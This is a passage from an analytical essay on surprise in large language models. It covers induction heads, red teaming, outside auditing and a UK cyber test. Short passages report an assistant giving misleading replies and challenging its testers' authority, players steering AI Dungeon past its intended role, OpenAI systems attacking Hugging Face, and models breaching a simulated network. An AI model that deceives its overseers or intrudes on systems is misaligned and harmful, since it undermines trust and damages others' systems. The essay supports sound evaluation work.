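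Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that the choice affects the answer. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task. For example, if one sums these heads' average outputs on prompts full of antonyms and inserts the result into a prompt without examples, the model tends to produce antonyms. To identify such heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced each head's output in turn with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

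They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, while disabling one type of head at a time. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more. Disabling induction heads also seemed to reduce it, but this may be because heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion parameters did no more damage than disabling random heads. On Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design.

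Olsson's findings therefore hold for the quantity measured, but induction heads are not the main direct mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models, though they may help it develop. In the Pythia family, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. One could test this by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.

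Few-shot accuracy, which is what users care about, began to rise when the induction heads suddenly formed and then kept improving gradually, as did the strength of the function-vector heads. Abilities on other tasks may develop in several jumps. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, models that had to infer a task from examples instead of copying an answer went through several phases, with a different circuit in each.

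### Predicting when the heads form

Two papers from November 2025 try to predict the timing of the change. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of text sequences that a model processes before each update of its parameters, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They found that induction heads start to form after about N training tokens, where

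N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% but lowers the number of updates by 23%. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted public Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. A developer knows B and C before training starts, so in this case they can predict when a sudden internal change will happen.

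Whether induction heads form depends on the text. In further experiments, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the second token then followed it. If either was too low, no induction heads formed. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, probably because such short texts contain too few repetitions.

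Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a much simpler case, a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The model receives N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. They prove that under idealised conditions, including weights that all start at zero, the time until an induction head forms grows in proportion to N².

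Their analysis also suggests why the change is sudden. The final copying step develops first, because even copying an average of everything in the context is slightly better than nothing. The matching step can then start to improve, but its training signal is very weak, proportional to 1/N², so for a long time little seems to happen. Once matching works, the signal for the previous-token step becomes strong, and that step forms quickly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) likewise attributes the sudden formation to three interacting parts, identified by holding some of a network's internal activity fixed while it trained on synthetic data.

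The two 2025 papers seem to conflict on long contexts, which slow the formation of induction heads in Muşat's model but reduce the number of updates needed in Aoyama's. In Muşat's task, a longer context only adds wrong answers to choose from, but in ordinary text it also adds repetitions to learn from and more tokens per update.

Aoyama's formula is less accurate for Olsson's small models, which processed about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192. It predicts that their induction heads would start to form at around 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues reported the phase change at 1 to 3 billion. Those sequences were longer than the ones used to derive the formula, and the slow rise in learning rate may have delayed the change. Both papers began with a circuit that researchers had already identified and analyzed, so neither provides a way to predict a jump that nobody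 has observed.

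## Unknown capabilities and the policy conclusions

A capability can surprise a model's developer even if it emerges gradually, because developers can measure only the skills they think to test. The Anthropic paper's argument also rests on the facts that people can type anything into a language model and that nobody can foresee exactly what it will write back. Both would be true even if no capability ever appeared suddenly.

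One of the paper's examples is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could steer the game to any topic, which gave them access to the general-purpose model underneath. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that players could reach the full range of GPT-3's abilities this way, which is a little too strong. The post they cite, by the game's creator Nick Walton, warned that the game was a poor test of GPT-3, partly because the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt. Still, players could clearly use the game for many things besides fantasy role-play.

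Even a familiar request can produce an unexpected answer. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant with 52 billion parameters to say something offensive. It instead listed offensive behaviour by other AI systems, with errors about IBM's Watson and Microsoft's Tay. When they asked whether it was sure, its replies were misleading and challenged their authority.

### The recidivism experiment

To show how a harmful skill can go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They say language models should not do this, and they agree with critics who think no machine-learning system should. They chose the task because the harm is obvious, and they expect subtler cases to exist.

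The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It included whether each person reoffended and their risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that uses 137 facts about a defendant, not including race. The news organisation ProPublica had found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Two other researchers then asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to make predictions from short descriptions of defendants, and these predictions had similar faults.

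Ganguli and colleagues gave language models the same descriptions, each listing a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They also included 50 randomly chosen labelled examples in the prompt, less than 1% of the data. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

| | 52B model, race left out | 52B model, race included | COMPAS |
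| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| Black-to-white ratio of false positive rates | 1.5 | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | not given | 30% | 45% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | not given | 12.6% | 24% |

Among people who did not reoffend, the false positive rate is the share predicted to reoffend. A ratio of 1 would mean Black and white defendants faced this error equally often. Accuracy increased with model size, and the ratio rose smoothly starting at about 12 billion parameters. Including race made the errors more unequal without making the predictions noticeably more accurate.

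The absolute rates complicate the comparison with COMPAS. The language model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups, but it was also slightly less accurate overall, so it presumably missed more people who did reoffend. (The two rates in the table imply a ratio of about 2.4 rather than 2.21, a small inconsistency in the paper.)

Ganguli and colleagues caution that no algorithm can satisfy all of the many measures of fairness at once. When they compared accuracy for Black and white defendants instead, they found no clear trend with model size. Data of this kind also contain errors and biases that make them a poor guide to effects in real courts. The researchers also knew what to look for, since ProPublica had already publicised the problem. The experiment shows that a developer could have a model with this skill and not know it, but it doesn't document anyone being surprised.

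In a separate test, the toxicity of the models' writing also rose smoothly with size, as scored by an automated detector with known biases. Ganguli and colleagues use the phrase "abrupt emergence" when discussing recidivism, but neither harm depended on an abrupt change. Both were surprising only because nobody had looked for them. Better forecasts would not have helped, because a forecaster first has to choose a skill to forecast.

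### The argument from incentives

The paper's policy argument combines this uncertainty with the predictability of loss:

1. Scaling laws let a developer estimate what a better model will cost and roughly what it will return, so the investment is less risky.
2. Economic, scientific and prestige motives all push organisations to build large models and deploy them.
3. Nobody fully knows beforehand what a model can do, what people will ask of it or how it will respond.
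4. Unless incentives change, more organisations will therefore deploy models whose harms they cannot foresee.

The scientific motive for building large models is that researchers need them for study and for testing new algorithms. The prestige of having one helps a company recruit researchers and sell unrelated services, and can serve national pride. The obstacles Ganguli and colleagues list are cost, a shortage of suitable engineers, unsolved safety problems and a lack of standards for deployment. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train. About a decade earlier, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, then one of the larger AI models, for a few thousand dollars on a desktop computer.

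Ganguli et al. offer two sets of data. The first is a timeline of models of roughly GPT-3's size or larger. Between GPT-3's announcement in 2020 and early 2022, organisations in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced nine more, with a burst about a year after GPT-3. The second set covers who runs the largest AI experiments. The computing power used in these experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, while the share of them run by universities had fallen sharply. The largest language models that anyone could download for free had between 6 and 20 billion parameters.

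### How well the premises hold

The claim that returns are predictable is less well supported than the claim that costs are. A developer can calculate a return only if performance on some valuable task improves steadily as loss falls, and in the paper's one worked example, film ratings, the calculation would have led a developer not to invest. Ganguli and colleagues answer that a company can rely on averages. The owner of a search engine, for example, need not know which queries a better model will improve. That is reasonable for a large company with many uses for a model, but less so for a start-up with one product.

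The timeline fits the account of motives, but it would look much the same if rivals had copied GPT-3 because it worked. It also counts announcements rather than deployments. The figures on universities are rough too, because the researchers counted an experiment as industrial if its first author had both a university and a company affiliation, and they had no data on many models that companies use internally. However, their forecast that more organisations would build models has held up well. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covered about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, though many were probably variants of the same originals.

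The best-supported premise is that developers don't fully know what their models will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company suspended access.

A hazardous ability can also go from absent to reliable between one model and its successor. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test of whether models can break into a simulated, well-defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive,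 Henry de Zoete, as writing of the simulated network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result is also weak evidence that capabilities appear abruptly with scale, as is any pass-or-fail comparison of successive commercial models. But it shows that a specialist government body can misjudge when models will acquire a dangerous skill.

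The case fits the rest of the argument less well. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and Constantin reports that OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. OpenAI therefore released a model with a known hazard, relying on safeguards to contain it. Ganguli and colleagues worried mainly about harms that developers cannot foresee, but developers face the same commercial pressure when they can foresee the harm.

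The conclusion also depends on an assumption the paper doesn't spell out, that developers do not bear the full consequences of the harm their models cause. If they did, they would have a reason to test a model for longer when they didn't know what it could do. The assumption matters when judging the paper's five proposals, because four of them mainly produce knowledge and only the one on governance would change incentives directly.

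### Computing power for universities

Ganguli and colleagues want governments to fund computing facilities where academics can study large models, and want universities and public bodies to pay enough to keep skilled staff. They reason that academics care more about knowledge than profit and bring a wider range of expertise. They also argue that the cost is modest compared with other large scientific projects. Training a frontier model in 2022 cost roughly one to ten million dollars, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost five billion dollars to build.

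Ganguli and colleagues accept that giving more people the means to train large models adds risk, especially if safety depends on developers coordinating, but they think the added risk is small. Commercial incentives are already increasing the number of developers, and academics have much less reason to deploy a model commercially. This argument doesn't cover a university that publishes its model for anyone to download, since other people can then deploy it.

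In 2022 a US government task force was still studying a National AI Research Resource, one of the paper's examples. The resource began as a pilot in January 2024, connecting researchers with companies such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GovExec (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the National Science Foundation's research infrastructure. The foundation is setting up an operations centre, which it says will coordinate the providers of computing, data and models and run a national portal.

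The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it, Bruch (2026) reports. That works out to $7 million a year, about the price of one frontier training run in 2022, and pays for coordination rather than large amounts of computing. MeriTalk adds that a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to formally establish the resource. Because the scheme relies partly on companies for its resources, it is an imperfect way to make universities a counterweight to industry.

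### Red teaming

A red team tries to make a system fail before an outsider does. Ganguli and colleagues borrow this practice from computer security. They recommend that developers test models with both fixed sets of difficult inputs, which are easy to repeat, and long conversations, in which a person can follow up on a strange answer. They also recommend that developers plan in advance how to change a model in response to what they find, and that they publish their methods. They suggest that developers could pay prizes to people who find repeatable ways to break a model. They also foresee a commercial market for red teaming and call for more automated methods.

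By 2026 large companies were investing in that market. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years to build up such work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is still no settled system for funding independent evaluation. This is awkward because the value of an evaluation depends on the evaluator's willingness to report bad news.

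### Governance

Ganguli et al. propose that developers agree on best practices, perhaps through an outside body, and give other people some influence over deployment. For example, an oversight body could publicly censure a company that ignored its advice, or a company could elect board members to represent academia and civil society. Ganguli et al. also say governments should measure what deployed systems can do, support independent auditing, and turn voluntary practices into standards and laws where necessary.

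Outside auditing has advanced furthest at two companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require some redactions. METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusion but must trust its judgement about much of the evidence.

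In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

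Critics told the US broadcaster NPR that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research is allowed to explain the limits of its access publicly, which is a useful safeguard because readers can then judge what its team could have found.

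The problem has changed since 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues wrote mostly about harm after deployment. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies because some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model internally. Apollo points to an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says that a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

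Governments have also become more involved. AI companies, including Anthropic, have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a bill that the auditing organisation AVERI had endorsed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditors' access to non-public information as becoming a legal obligation. So far, though, outsiders have mostly gained the ability to inspect and publish, which is less than the power over deployment that the 2022 paper suggested companies try giving them.

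### Evaluation tools and research into jumps

Ganguli and colleagues distinguish between tests of known capabilities and tools that search for new ones, for instance by trying many prompts. They ask research funders to support both the builders and the critics of such tools, and ask companies and independent laboratories to invest as well. The search tools matter most for the problem in the recidivism experiment, because a fixed test covers only what its designer thought to include.

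Progress since then has been clearer on keeping tests trustworthy. MINT Research describes AILuminate, a benchmark whose administrators keep the test prompts private and hold some in reserve, so that developers cannot prepare their models for them. Evaluators still depend on developers, however. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR also warned that its measurement on a standard set of software tasks depended heavily on how it analysed the runs.

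The British cyber test comes closer to an open-ended search because its designers left the route open and did not deliberately plant a way in, though they still chose which hazard to test for. The institute took five months to build the test, and the models solved it the first time they tried, so evaluators may struggle to build hard tests as fast as developers improve their models.

The last proposal is to study how common abrupt jumps are, which tasks have them, what causes them, and whether any measurement gives advance warning. Ganguli and colleagues suggest systematically surveying tasks, including commercial ones, and trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Lourie and colleagues' review of 46 tasks is a start on the survey, and researchers studying induction heads have traced at least one sudden change to its mechanism.

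Advance warning of new capabilities would be the most useful result for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Patel and colleagues' measures are a promising step because they can detect progress on a task before a model succeeds at it. But someone must first choose the task and supply a worked solution, so the measures cannot detect a skill that nobody has thought to test.
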